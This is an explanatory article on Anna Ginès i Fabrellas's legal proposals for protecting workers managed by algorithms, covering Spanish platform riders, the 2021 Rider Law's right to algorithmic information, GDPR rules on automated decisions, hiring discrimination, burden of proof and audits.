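# Anna Ginès i Fabrellas's proposals for protecting workers managed by algorithms

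## Platform work and the case for regulating algorithms, 2016–2021

Anna Ginès i Fabrellas is a Spanish labour lawyer who studies algorithmic management, the use of software to make or prepare decisions about workers, such as hiring, task allocation, scheduling, pay and dismissal. She is an associate professor at Esade, part of Universitat Ramon Llull in Barcelona, and directs its Institute for Labor Studies. According to her Esade staff profile, *Anna Ginès i Fabrellas*, she studied law and economics at Pompeu Fabra University and won a doctoral prize there for work on compensation for workplace accidents and occupational diseases. She led LABORAlgorithm, a publicly funded project on profiling and automated decisions in employment. She and Raquel Serrano Olivares of the University of Barcelona lead a later project, DigitalWORK, which runs from September 2024 to August 2027. According to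 Esade's *DigitalWORK*, the project is meant to produce legal proposals and practical guidelines for making the digitalisation of work fair and transparent.

Her proposals on algorithms grew out of a narrower question: whether people who deliver food or drive passengers through an app are employees.

### The law in outline

The Workers' Statute (Estatuto de los Trabajadores), Spain's main employment law, gives employees maximum hours, minimum rest and paid holidays, but does not cover the self-employed. Article 1.1 defines an employee as someone who voluntarily does paid work on another's account and within another's sphere of organisation and direction. Two elements of that definition decide most disputes. One is dependence, meaning that the employer directs the work. The other is *ajenidad*, roughly "working on another's account", meaning that someone else owns the essential means of production,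 deals with the market and carries the business risk. Ginès i Fabrellas (2018) points out in *Diez retos del trabajo en plataformas digitales para el ordenamiento jurídico-laboral español* that what the parties call their contract makes no difference to whether the worker is an employee.

Employees also have collective rights. Their representatives are entitled to be informed and consulted about company decisions. In Spain, these representatives are the works council or, in smaller workplaces, the staff delegates.

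The other relevant law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 limits fully automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement, when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as losing access to a job. Articles 13 and 14 require the company to disclose that it makes such decisions and to give meaningful information about their logic and likely consequences. Much algorithmic management falls outside Article 22 because a manager plays a real part in the decision.

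### Control without orders

In January 2016, Ginès i Fabrellas and Gálvez Duran argued in *Sharing economy vs. uber economy y las fronteras del Derecho del Trabajo* that apps had not moved the borders of labour law and that Uber's drivers were employees under the existing tests. They contrasted Uber, which selected drivers, fixed fares and removed drivers who fell short, with BlaBlaCar, which only introduced drivers to passengers who would share the cost of a journey. They doubted that any company could run its core business through a crowd of genuine freelancers, because a uniform service requires the kind of detailed instructions that employers give.

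Riders decide when to log on and for how long. They can turn orders down, they bring their own bicycle and phone, and they earn by the delivery. In September 2019 the High Court of Justice of Madrid relied on facts like these when it found that a rider for Glovo, a delivery platform, was self-employed. Ginès concedes that the freedom to choose one's volume of work and the freedom to refuse it are typical of self-employment. Rubén Agote, another Spanish author, went further, arguing that riders cannot be employees because Spanish law has no employment relationship that a worker can start and stop at will.

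Ginès i Fabrellas replies that the freedom is largely formal, because riders who use it lose future work. Her article on working time, *El tiempo de trabajo en plataformas* (2021), describes how this happens.

1. The app records where riders are, how many hours they stay connected, whether they are available at peak times, which orders they accept or refuse, how long each delivery takes and what customers think of it.
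2. Software turns these records into a score or a ranking.
3. Riders with better scores get more orders, or first pick of the coming time slots.
4. The extra work raises their scores again, while riders who stayed away or refused orders fall further behind.

A rider's past conduct therefore determines their future work. Riders are free to stay at home on a Friday evening, but their access to work suffers the following week, without a manager having to say anything. Ginès notes that this incentive is strongest for people who depend on the income. A student who delivers for pocket money can ignore the score, so the argument applies to some riders more than others.

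The 2018 article had already cited official records as evidence of control. In December 2017 labour inspectors in Valencia found that riders for Deliveroo, another food-delivery platform, had to declare in advance which shifts they could work. Deliveroo then set the final timetable, which did not always match the riders' availability, and expelled some riders who failed to log on at their assigned hours. It also used location tracking to tell riders how to speed up. Uber's advice to its drivers on dress and music was nominally optional, but customers could read it and give a driver a lower rating for ignoring it. Some of this is familiar control exercised through an app, and it is the easiest part of the case to prove.

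Ginès's second argument is based on *ajenidad*. The business could not exist without the platform, the app and the algorithm, and the bicycles and phones that riders supply are minor tools by comparison. The platform also sets the prices, owns the brand and generally forbids workers to deal with customers outside the app. This argument does not depend on scoring, so it would still apply if a company dropped its scores, which it can do far more easily than drop its app.

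On 25 September 2020 Spain's Supreme Court, the Tribunal Supremo, took the same view of riders' status. Its *Ruling No. 805/2020* (2020) concerned one Glovo rider, who had signed first as an ordinary freelancer and later as an "economically dependent" one, a Spanish status for self-employed people who earn most of their income from one client. The full labour chamber heard the case and overturned the Madrid judgment of the year before. The decision was unanimous, according to Todolí Signes's *Comentario a la Sentencia que considera a los Riders empleados laborales* (2020). The Tribunal Supremo (2020) had announced the outcome and its refusal to refer the matter to the EU's Court of Justice in a communiqué two days before the date of the judgment.

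The court's reasoning on scores is close to Ginès's own. A rider who is unavailable at peak hours gets a lower score and so has less chance of further orders, which the judges held to be equivalent to losing "employment and pay". They treated location tracking as a significant sign of dependence because it lets the company supervise the work in real time. The Tribunal Supremo also cited Glovo's power to penalise riders for a range of conduct and the fact that they worked under its brand.

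Still, the decision concerned a single rider and was based on one company's rules. La Marea's *Golpe a Glovo* reported that the company respected the decision and was waiting for the government to define the regulatory framework. Ginès i Fabrellas notes that by November some delivery platforms had said they would keep their model until the law changed.

### Why employee status was not enough

Ginès holds that the work would have stayed precarious even if every rider had become an employee, because much of the insecurity comes from the business model rather than from riders' employment status. Platforms break a service into very short tasks, offer them to a crowd of workers, and engage someone only when a customer places an order, for as long as the order takes.

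She argues that, in legal terms, this is a de facto zero-hours contract, which guarantees no hours and therefore no pay. In *The zero-hour contract in platform work*, Ginès Fabrellas (2019) considered whether to ban or embrace such contracts, which Britain, Greece and Italy allowed at the time. Spanish law already rules them out indirectly, because the contract or a collective agreement has to fix ordinary working hours and the Workers' Statute caps overtime at 80 hours a year.

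The platform version of a zero-hours contract is harsher than the conventional one in at least one respect. A rider can spend a long stretch logged on and ready to leave at once without earning anything, whereas a shop assistant on a conventional zero-hours contract is either at work or free to do something else. Since riders' waiting time costs the platform nothing, it has a strong incentive to sign up more riders than it needs. Customers then get quick deliveries, while riders compete for orders by staying connected longer and at worse hours.

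The evidence for this last step is suggestive. Ginès cites COLLEEM II, a European survey in which about two thirds of platform workers worked weekends, a similar share worked nights, and platform workers put in longer hours than people in conventional jobs. But she also notes that most of them had another job, which must account for part of those hours. The survey cannot separate the algorithm's influence from the effect of holding a second job.

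Game-like rewards add to the pressure. Platforms award points, levels and rankings, and newcomers have to work their way up by logging long hours and accepting every job. Ginès i Fabrellas acknowledges that this can motivate people and speed up the work, but it also means that workers are constantly monitored and can easily lose their position. Working less one week because of an injury or a sick child can reduce a rider's earnings the next, as can an undeserved poor rating.

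Ginès also describes "algorithmic insecurity", a term she takes from the researchers Alex Wood and Vili Lehdonvirta. Riders' hours and pay depend on criteria they do not know. They get a rough idea from experience, and some share what they have noticed, but platforms commonly change the criteria without telling anyone, which makes earlier guesses useless. Riders therefore log on when they would rather not and accept orders they would rather refuse, in case it affects their hours or pay. Secrecy strengthens the platform's control, because a rider who knew that refusals carried little weight would feel freer to refuse. Ginès relies here on other people's fieldwork and on press reports, and she explains how the insecurity arises better than she establishes how common it is.

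### Remedies within existing law

Ginès i Fabrellas rejects the special rules for platforms that many of her colleagues wanted. Some Spanish labour lawyers, along with Adigital, a trade association whose members included Uber, Glovo and Deliveroo, proposed adapting the "economically dependent" status to platform work. Adrián Todolí Signes accepted that riders were employees but proposed a special employment relationship in which they would choose their own hours. Ginès i Fabrellas argued in 2018 that a tailor-made category would reward companies whose competitive advantage came from fraudulent use of self-employment, and would encourage others to outsource in the same way.

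The working-time article instead makes four proposals that rest on law already in force or already adopted.

The first is to hire riders on part-time contracts, which are very flexible in Spain. An employee with more than ten contracted hours a week can agree to work up to 30% more, and permanent staff can accept a further 15% when the company offers it. A collective agreement can double both figures. A permanent rider with 20 contracted hours could therefore work up to 29, or 38 under such an agreement. Ginès thinks this flexibility is excessive in general, but argues that because of it platforms can hardly complain of rigidity. The three days' notice for extra hours is poorly suited to an app that assigns orders in seconds, though a collective agreement can shorten it.

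Her second proposal is to count all time connected to the app as paid working time. EU law recognises only working time and rest, and a rider who is logged on and waiting is at the employer's disposal. She also relies on the EU court's *Matzak* judgment of 2018, which treated on-call time as working time where the worker had to respond quickly. The analogy is weaker for riders who may decline a call, unless the platform penalises refusals, for example through their scores. Platforms could pay less for waiting than for delivering, but they would still want fewer riders waiting, and riders would probably lose some of their freedom to log on at will, which Ginès acknowledges they value.

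Third, platforms should comply with the EU's 2019 directive on transparent and predictable working conditions, which member states had to implement by August 2022. It requires employers to tell workers with unpredictable schedules how many paid hours they are guaranteed and when they may be asked to work. Workers can refuse assignments outside those times, or at too short notice, without penalty, and they are due compensation when the employer cancels late. Read literally, the directive would stop a platform from lowering a rider's score for refusing one of these assignments.

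The fourth proposal would address algorithmic insecurity by giving workers the right to know the logic the company uses to distribute tasks and time slots, set pay and disconnect people from the app. For Ginès, this right covers the criteria, their relative weight and the consequences of not meeting them, but not the source code, which few riders could read.

Her book *El trabajo en plataformas digitales*, also from 2021, adds two practical proposals. Riders should earn at least the minimum wage in proportion to the time they are connected, however few orders come in. And because nobody knows in advance which days they will work, platforms should be able to report those days to the social security system early in the following month, as Spanish market-research firms already do for some of their staff. If platform work is ordinary employment, ordinary employment law should cover it, so modest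 proposals like these should be enough.

Collective rights are harder to secure for platform riders. They are scattered across a city, work irregularly and leave often, so they may struggle to elect representatives. Ginès i Fabrellas suggested electronic voting, online participation and mass log-offs as a form of strike.

### From riders to every workplace

Three of the four working-time proposals address problems specific to on-demand work. The other, the right to know the algorithm's logic, applies more widely, because warehouses, banks and hospitals can also score their staff. In May 2021 Spain passed the Rider Law (Royal Decree-Law 9/2021), which presumes delivery riders to be employees and gives worker representatives in any company a right to information on algorithms. In *El derecho a conocer el algoritmo*, a commentary on the law, Ginès i Fabrellas (2021) accepted that algorithms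 make staffing decisions faster and cheaper, but named four risks that arise wherever employers use them.

The first risk is surveillance, because profiling and automated decisions need data, and collecting it extends the employer's power to watch people at work. The second is that a company can infer things about workers that they never disclosed, and they may not know what it has concluded. The third is discrimination, since biased variables or data can build unequal treatment into the system and make it permanent. The fourth is that employers may use systems they do not understand to avoid responsibility for decisions about people's jobs that they could not themselves explain.

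Ginès states these risks in a single paragraph and gives no cases, so in 2021 they were closer to a research agenda than to findings. They still change what regulation has to achieve. A court can correct a rider's status afterwards by looking at how the work was done, but a job applicant filtered out by a program may never learn that there was anything to take to court.

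## The right to know the algorithm: the Rider Law of 2021

One of the Rider Law's two provisions is about riders. The other added a letter (d) to Article 64.4 of the Workers' Statute, which lists what a company must tell its worker representatives. Those representatives now have the right to know the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind any algorithm or artificial intelligence system that affects decisions on working conditions or on getting and keeping a job, and this right also covers profiling.

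According to the preamble to *Real Decreto-ley 9/2021, de 11 de mayo*, published in Spain's official gazette (BOE, 2021), the government, the unions CCOO and UGT, and the employers' associations CEOE and CEPYME agreed on the wording on 10 March 2021, after talks that began in October 2020. The decree appeared on 12 May, and the duty to inform took effect on 12 August. In September, an ordinary law, Law 12/2021, re-enacted the same right (BOE, 2021).

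### Which companies and which decisions

The law's nickname is misleading because, as Ginès i Fabrellas stresses, the duty applies to every company that uses such systems, whatever its business. It also applies whether the software decides alone or a manager takes part, because the algorithm only has to "affect" the decision.

Adrián Todolí Signes, the labour lawyer who had proposed a special employment relationship for riders, read the clause the same way. In *Cambios normativos en la digitalización del trabajo* (2021), he writes that software triggers the duty even if it only supports a manager's decision. He adds that an algorithm, in the dictionary sense, is an ordered and finite set of operations for solving a problem, and need not run on a computer. On that reading, the duty would also cover a paper points table for awarding bonuses, which is probably more than the negotiators intended.

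In May 2022 the Labour Ministry published a guide by a committee of five experts, including Ginès and Todolí. In *Algorithmic information in the workplace*, Galdon Clavell, Ginès i Fabrellas and colleagues (2022) admit that specialists disagree on what the law means by "parameters", "rules" and "instructions". They take "parameters" to cover the variables and their weights, and "rules and instructions" to mean the steps that lead to the decision, whether a programmer wrote them or the system learned them from data. The company must also name the software and its supplier, and explain how far a person can depart from the result. It must provide all this information before it first uses the system, and again before it changes the variables, the weights or any other feature.

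The guide is an expert interpretation, and a company could contest parts of it in court. For example, the committee wants companies to describe a system's training data, because it interprets "instructions" as including that data. A year earlier, Todolí had doubted that the clause covered training data.

Ginès i Fabrellas called the new right pioneering in Europe because it lets representatives check whether a company's automated decisions are lawful. But the title of the same editorial calls the law a missed opportunity. She was disappointed partly because the presumption of employment covers only delivery platforms, not cleaning and care platforms, where most workers are women. She also objected that the law gives representatives no figures on what the automated systems actually do, and gives workers no right of their own to information about the algorithms.

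### No figures on results

Suppose a delivery company bases half of each rider's score on hours worked at peak times. The workers' representatives can see this criterion and may suspect that it hurts riders with small children, but they cannot tell how many orders those riders lose. Ginès i Fabrellas argues that only statistics on the system's effect on hiring, promotion, pay and dismissal would show whether it discriminates or works unfairly.

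Todolí Signes also saw that Article 64.4(d) entitles representatives to a general description in advance, but not to the decisions the software then makes. Todolí thought Article 64.5 of the Statute might help. It obliges companies to consult representatives on decisions that could significantly change how work is organised, and to give them adequate information for the consultation. Where a new system has that effect, representatives could arguably ask for its results and data as well.

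The 2022 guide makes a different argument. Article 64.3 already entitles representatives to information on how the company applies equality law between women and men, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues infer that the company must report the possible impact of its algorithms on equality. The gap is therefore smaller than the editorial suggests, but both arguments depend on interpretation. The guide's covers only equality between the sexes, and Todolí's applies only where a system changes the organisation of work enough to require consultation. Neither establishes the clear duty to hand over outcome statistics that Ginès wanted.

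### No right for the individual worker

One of the main disputes in the 2021 negotiations was over the unions' demand that workers themselves have the right to know the algorithm. The employers replied that the algorithm was a trade secret, and the final text did not include the right.

Ginès i Fabrellas found the negotiators' debate over this right surprising, because many riders already had it. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, which applies directly in Spain, already entitled workers to learn the logic of fully automated decisions. Article 13 covers data that a company collects from the person concerned, and Article 14 covers data that it gets elsewhere.

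This argument is good when applied to platforms, where software often gives orders with no manager involved. It is weaker for a bank where a manager uses a score to help decide promotions, because the GDPR duties apply to fully automated decisions, which Article 22 defines narrowly. For the bank's staff, an individual right as broad as Article 64.4(d) would have been new, so the employers had a real reason to resist it. Ginès presents the omission mainly as a lost chance to remind companies of the GDPR and to settle when, how often and in what form they must give explanations, which if anything understates what the workers lost.

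Ginès thinks a worker could not rely on Article 64.4(d) directly, because the clause does not provide for an individual right. She regrets this. The information representatives receive may also be a trade secret, in which case Article 65 of the Statute would require them to keep it confidential. A delegate might then know exactly how much refusing an order counts against a rider and not be free to tell the rider.

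The wording alone probably settles the point. The confidentiality argument is weaker where software decides alone, because the company must explain the logic to each affected worker anyway, so the delegates have much less to keep secret. Confidentiality matters most when a manager helps make the decision, since the worker then has no other source. Staff in a company without representatives are worse off still. Galdon Clavell and colleagues read the law to mean that such a company has to provide only the GDPR information, so an employee whose manager decides with the help of a score gets no explanation under either the Rider Law or the GDPR.

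Still, there is a case for giving the right to workers' representatives. Todolí Signes notes that companies often ignored the individual GDPR right, because a worker alone cannot tell when the company is breaking the rule and may fear reprisals for complaining. An individual right in the Workers' Statute would have had the same problem. But representatives cannot do everything for a rider, who needs to know the rules personally when deciding, for example, whether to work on Friday evening.

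### What an adequate explanation contains

The GDPR does not define "meaningful information about the logic involved". Ginès follows the Article 29 Working Party, the EU's former advisory group of data protection authorities, in asking for a clear and simple account of how the system works. The contents are those she had already listed for riders: the variables, their relative weight and the consequences. (Her list of 2024 is longer.)

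She again leaves out the source code. In Esade's *Do riders have the right to know the algorithm?*, she notes that it may be a trade secret on which the company's profits depend. The Ministry's guide does not require companies to disclose it either.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues give the example of a simplified delivery platform. Its software excludes riders more than 1 km from the restaurant, then scores the others half on distance and half on their availability at peak times over the previous two weeks. The rider with the highest score gets the first offer. The notice below illustrates how this system could be explained to riders. Its points scale and consequences are invented.

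> Software decides which rider we offer each order to, and no manager reviews its choice. It considers riders who are online, are not already carrying an order and are within 1 km of the restaurant. It uses your location and your connection times. Your score is the average of two marks out of 10, one for distance and one for availability. The distance mark is 10 at the restaurant's door and falls steadily to 0 at 1 km. The availability mark is one point for each hour you were online at peak times in the past two weeks, up to 10. We offer the order first to the rider with the highest score and, if that rider declines, to the next. Declining does not lower your score. If you spend fewer peak hours online, you will probably get fewer offers over the following two weeks. We do not use the score to set your rate per delivery or to close your account.

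A rider can check the result with simple arithmetic. Someone 200 metres away with four peak hours scores 8 for distance and 4 for availability, an average of 6. A colleague 600 metres away with nine peak hours scores 4 for distance and 9 for availability, an average of 6.5, and receives the offer. With two more peak hours, the nearer rider would have averaged 7 and received it instead.

Fixed weights suit a points system like this one. But a model trained on thousands of past cases may weigh the same variable differently for different people, so a single percentage could mislead. Under the guide, companies disclose whether their system is a "black box" of this kind, but workers can't learn from that disclosure why they lost a shift.

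### Trade secrets before the EU's Court of Justice

A case about a phone contract tested the employers' objection. A mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency had told her, among other things, that it gave certain data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that suggested very good credit. It cited trade secrecy and refused to tell her more.

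In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person subject to a fully automated decision can require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also cannot avoid giving an explanation by arguing that its system is too complicated to explain.

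This supports Ginès's main point that workers have a right to an explanation, which is different from a right to the code. The ruling concerns Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets people request information, whereas she relied on the duties to inform in Articles 13 and 14, but the judges treated the three articles as a whole. They also helped settle a debate that Todolí Signes had described in 2021. Most scholars, including Ginès, thought the GDPR entitled people to a general description before any decision and reasons afterwards, while a minority thought it entitled them only to the description. The judges recognised a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result, so a rider whom software has disconnected can ask why.

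The employers' 2021 position on secrecy no longer holds, at least for fully automated decisions. A company that believes the information contains a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian rule did. Secrecy can still limit what a worker learns in a particular case, and getting an answer may take years. The customer won a final judgment against the agency in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the case reached the court in Luxembourg.

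The ruling gives less support to Ginès's demand for relative weights. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose its mathematical formula and the value it gave the customer on each factor. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not make either a general requirement, and suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. That may satisfy someone who wants one phone contract, but a rider goes through the same selection many times a week and has to plan around it. Riders have a good practical reason to demand the weights, which are more useful for planning than an account of one lost order.

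CCOO, one of the unions that negotiated the Rider Law, wants to apply the ruling to Article 64.4(d). In a legal study of November 2025 annexed to its guide for representatives, *La regulación laboral de la gestión algorítmica* (2025), the union's lawyers argue that a company may not withhold information from representatives until a neutral body (the data protection agency, the labour inspectorate or the labour courts) has considered the matter. They also argue that representatives should have access to source code when checking the system requires it, and cite a Spanish Supreme Court ruling of September 2025 on BOSCO, a government program that manages a discount on electricity bills.

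The argument about source code is weak, because the Supreme Court granted access to BOSCO's code under the constitutional right to public information, which does not obviously apply to a private employer's software. The argument about secrecy is more plausible, though the EU court in Luxembourg was interpreting an individual's data protection rights and did not consider works councils. According to the Rider Law's preamble, as published in the BOE, information about the employment effects of algorithms does not call trade secrets into question. A union can take this to mean that companies can disclose the parameters without revealing any secrets, while an employer can take it to mean that the secrets stay protected.

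Ginès points out in Esade's *Opening the black box* (2026) that many companies buy their algorithms and lack full access to how they work, so some could not fully explain them even if they wanted to. She would require companies to understand the system and explain it to worker representatives. In practice, a company would have to get the variables and weights from its supplier before signing the contract, since it would have little leverage afterwards.

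## Discrimination, human involvement and audits, 2022–2024

Ginès's later work moves from riders to job applicants, who find it harder to learn how software treats them because they have no colleagues to compare notes with and many never hear why a company rejected them. *Analítica de personas y discriminación algorítmica en procesos de selección y contratación* (Ginès i Fabrellas, 2024) describes four kinds of hiring software: programs that analyse video interviews, compare applicants' CVs with those of a company's best staff, scan applicants' social media, or score applicants on computer games. In one Pymetrics game, players earn money by inflating balloons and lose it if a balloon bursts. Employers use the results to predict traits such as attention, learning speed and risk aversion.

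Ginès accepts that these tools can make it much easier to sort thousands of applications, but notes that they also increase the number a company receives. She cites a worldwide survey in which use of such "people analytics" rose from 10% in 2016 to 39% in 2020.

### How software comes to discriminate

A company can build discrimination into an algorithm by choosing what it measures, even if the software has no information about workers' health or families. Ginès i Fabrellas's slides for a CCOO training course, *Sesgos y discriminación algorítmica* (2024), give the example of Deliveroo's algorithm in Italy, which a court in Bologna found discriminatory in November 2020. According to Esade's *Algorithms and discrimination in the workplace*, an article on her research, scores based on peak-time availability penalise riders even when they are absent because of illness, disability, a strike or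 caring for a relative.

Bias can also come from training data. Amazon built a hiring tool from its previous ten years of recruitment, in which it had hired mostly men. The tool learned to treat men as a better fit for the company and rejected CVs containing the word "woman". Sáez Lara (2020), in *El algoritmo como protagonista de la relación laboral*, writes that Amazon dropped the tool after a year of use, whereas Ginès says only that the company intended to use it. Either way, the case is good evidence that a model can learn a bias nobody programmed, but it doesn't show how many women missed out on a job.

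A third source is the proxy variable, which is available information used in place of something the employer cannot observe. The start-up Gild gave more than six million programmers a score out of 100, based partly on their "social capital" in the online programming community. Its model found that good programmers tended to visit a particular Japanese manga site. Gild admitted that reading manga did not make anyone a better programmer, but visiting the site still raised a person's score slightly. Ginès argues that this could disadvantage women, because manga often has highly sexual content. Rewarding time spent on programming forums could also disadvantage them, because women do more of the caring at home and some forums have been hostile to them. This is plausible, but she gives no scores for women and men, so the example illustrates a risk of discrimination but does not prove that it occurred.

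In the union slides, Ginès adds discrimination that comes from a system's effects and gives the example of just-in-time scheduling software. The software may treat all staff identically, but shifts announced at short notice are harder for someone who has to arrange childcare.

The Gild case dates from 2013, the press reports on Amazon's tool from 2018 and the Bologna judgment from 2020. Ginès was still using all three in her lectures in Dublin, *Equality, AI, Algorithms and Automated Decisions* (2025), and in Tirana, *Inteligjenca artificiale dhe barazia gjinore* (2026). These old cases show how bias arises, but they are weak evidence of how often it affects hiring now.

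### Whether existing law is enough

Ginès thinks most algorithmic discrimination is indirect discrimination, meaning that a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. She therefore sees no need for a new legal category. One of her examples is a program that marks down candidates with career gaps, which disadvantages people who stopped work because of illness or disability, or to look after children or other relatives. A game that scores reaction speed can also discriminate against some disabled candidates when the job does not require speed.

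Ginès i Fabrellas calls it direct discrimination when software uses a protected characteristic itself. T-Mobile, for example, limited a job advert on Facebook to people aged 18 to 30, although a US court dismissed the resulting case on procedural grounds. She also classes Amazon's tool as direct discrimination because it rejected women automatically.

The category of discrimination affects how an employer can defend itself. An employer can justify indirect discrimination by showing that it had a legitimate aim and used appropriate and necessary means. It has much less room to justify choosing by sex. Fabregat Monfort (2024) explains in *Procesos de selección algorítmica y discriminación (I)* that an employer may do so if, for instance, being a man or a woman is an essential requirement of the job. She also stresses that the employer is responsible for the choice even if it simply follows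 the algorithm.

Sáez Lara, a labour law professor at the University of Córdoba, had argued in 2020 that discrimination law needed extending. She objected that courts had developed the test for indirect discrimination for identifiable criteria, such as an aptitude test, whose relevance to the job a judge can examine. Software that learns from data may link social media habits to job performance with no explanation for the link. She wanted legislators to widen the law again, as they had when they added indirect discrimination to direct discrimination. She also discussed an American proposal to treat any system with an adverse effect on a protected group as discriminatory in itself, unless the employer proves that it is necessary. Ginès lists Daniel Pérez del Prado and Adrián Todolí Signes among the others who would extend protection.

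The unexplained link is probably less of a problem than Sáez Lara suggests. Under the existing test, the employer has to justify the practice, so an employer that cannot say why a variable matters to the job should lose. A court could also treat the whole ranking system as the "practice" without having to isolate one variable. Sáez Lara's argument is stronger at the earlier stage, when an applicant has to show that there is any disadvantage, and Ginès largely agrees with her there.

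Software may also disadvantage people who belong to no protected group. Some employers favour applicants who live nearby because they are likely to stay longer. Ginès argues that this can discriminate by income or ethnic origin, since poorer people and migrants more often live on the edge of a city. The EU's employment equality directives do not list income, but Sáez Lara points out that the Spanish constitution also covers "any other personal or social condition or circumstance". The gap in protection is therefore smaller in Spain than it might be elsewhere.

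### Who has to prove what

Under Article 181.2 of Spain's law on labour courts, a claimant only has to establish indications that the employer violated a fundamental right. The employer must then prove that it had an objective and reasonable justification and acted proportionately. Statistics can be enough to shift the burden of proof, and Ginès cites the EU court's *Kenny* judgment of 2013 in support. However, the employer usually holds the statistics.

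Ginès would therefore let bias in the training data also shift the burden of proof to the employer. Her reasons are that biased data is the most common cause of algorithmic discrimination, and that research has found that models trained on it reproduce the bias and can magnify it. An applicant who showed that a model was trained on ten years of mostly male recruitment would not also have to prove how it affected women. The employer could still defend itself, for example by showing that the model passed women and men at similar rates.

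This rule seems sensible as long as employers keep the results to themselves. It would apply to many employers, including some that had corrected the problem before using the model, because almost any technology company's hiring history is mostly male. But a company that has tested its system can answer the claim fairly easily, and the rule would give others a reason to test theirs. The applicant would still need to know what data the model was trained on. Ginès thinks the GDPR's "logic involved" includes this information, but the regulation does not mention it expressly.

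### When a person takes part

Ginès reads Article 22 of the GDPR as a general prohibition on fully automated decisions, with exceptions. The exception most useful to employers allows such decisions when they are necessary for entering into or performing a contract. Sáez Lara suggests that a very large number of applicants could make automated decisions necessary. Even then, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene.

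Article 22 still applies when a person merely signs off on an automated decision. For the decision to fall outside the article, the reviewer must consider the information and be able to change the result. This still leaves a large gap, because Article 22 does not cover decisions in which a person plays a meaningful part. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), found that most current systems assist managers rather than fully automate their decisions.

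Ginès narrows the gap with an argument about hiring. Suppose software ranks several hundred candidates and recruiters interview the top 20. Ginès argues that the ranking is itself a fully automated decision, whatever happens afterwards. The company might call the process a human decision because people choose whom to hire, but the candidates below twentieth place were rejected without anyone reading their applications.

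The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Asunto C-634/21* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay a debt, and banks use its scores when deciding on loans. The court held that such a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22, even if a bank employee makes the final choice. The borrower must show that the score carried decisive weight, according to *El scoring de Schufa* (2024). The judgment does not discuss workers, but Aza (2024), in *Scores as Decisions?*, considers it significant for algorithmic decisions at work.

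Ginès does not discuss SCHUFA in her article, but the judgment supports her argument and may apply beyond her example. A recruiter who opens every file but nearly always follows the score is in much the same position as the bank employee. To prove this, a candidate would need to know how often recruiters departed from the score, which only the employer knows. Ginès was due to speak about the prohibition and the latest case law on 25 June 2026, at the Universitat de València's *II Congreso La IA en el mundo del trabajo* (2026).

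Her 2024 article gives much less detail on what human involvement should consist of. She would make companies disclose the degree of "qualified human intervention" in a decision, but she does not specify who should review it, how much time they need, or what training and authority they should have. This is one of the weaker parts of her proposals, because a reviewer who simply approves every automated decision does not protect workers. Anna Levitina wants companies to consider reviewers' competence, knowledge and moral character. Adams-Prassl (2025), a specialist in algorithmic management at Oxford, asks whether there should be a right to a human decision at all. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, proposes a simpler rule that would prohibit automated dismissal in all circumstances.

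### What companies would have to disclose

Ginès wants companies to inform both workers and their representatives about semi-automated as well as fully automated decisions. Her list is in line with the Labour Ministry's guide of 2022 and has three parts:

1. **Use.** The company identifies the technology, the decisions for which it uses it and how far a qualified person takes part.
2. **Operation.** It explains what profiles the system creates and which one it has assigned to the person. It also gives the variables, parameters and rules, the training and validation data, the system's accuracy or error rates, and any audits or impact assessments.
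3. **Consequences.** It explains how a decision could affect someone's chances of getting or keeping a job, or their working conditions.

The list does not expressly include the outcome statistics she had found missing from the Rider Law, but she deals with them separately. For hiring, she says it is essential to compare how many women and men apply with how many pass each stage. The table below uses invented figures to show how this would work. In this example, software draws up a shortlist, and managers then interview everyone on it.

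| Stage | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 600 | 400 |
| Shortlisted by the software | 240 (40% of applicants) | 80 (20% of applicants) |
| Hired after interview | 24 (10% of those interviewed) | 8 (10% of those interviewed) |

The software passes men at twice the rate of women, while the managers hire shortlisted men and women at the same rate. If sex and everything connected with it made no difference to the shortlist, chance would produce a gap this wide in fewer than one in a billion recruitment rounds. The hiring totals alone would be much weaker evidence, because with only 32 people hired, chance would produce a gap as large as the final one about one time in ten. This is a good reason to ask for figures at every stage.

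The shortlist figures should be enough to shift the burden of proof, but they do not show why the gap exists. Suppose the job is electrical maintenance and the software considers only applicants with an electrician's licence. If 300 of the men and 100 of the women have a licence, and the software shortlists 80% of the licensed applicants of each sex, the licence requirement accounts for the whole gap. An employer that needs licensed electricians then has a good defence.

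Now suppose the software considers only people without a career break, and these are the 300 men and 100 women. The arithmetic is the same, but the employer would have to show that the job requires an unbroken career. It is hard to think of a job that does.

Employers can produce figures like these most easily for sex, which they usually know. The GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnic origin and health, so companies would find it harder to compile the same table for race or disability. A small firm that hires two people a year would also learn little from its percentages.

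### Audits

Ginès would also require independent audits before a company uses a system and periodically afterwards, with the results going to worker representatives. Before use, an auditor could examine the training data and run test applications through the system. Fabregat Monfort's article helps explain why these early checks would not be enough. Discrimination is easier to detect in the results of a selection than beforehand, and many employers buy ready-made algorithms that take no account of the particular job. A criterion that is justified for one job may be unlawful for another, so a supplier's audit of its own product could not show that every customer's use of it is lawful.

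Lawyers who disagree with Ginès about legal categories share her support for independent audits. Sáez Lara supports them, and Todolí proposes recurring ones in *Specific risks of AI and potential effective regulation*. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI proposes annual impact assessments. Ginès's article doesn't specify how often audits should take place, who would accredit the auditors, how large a gap would count as a failure, or whether a company would have to stop using a system that failed. Without rules on these points, a company could commission a lenient audit and use it in court as evidence of good practice.

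### What the EU laws provide

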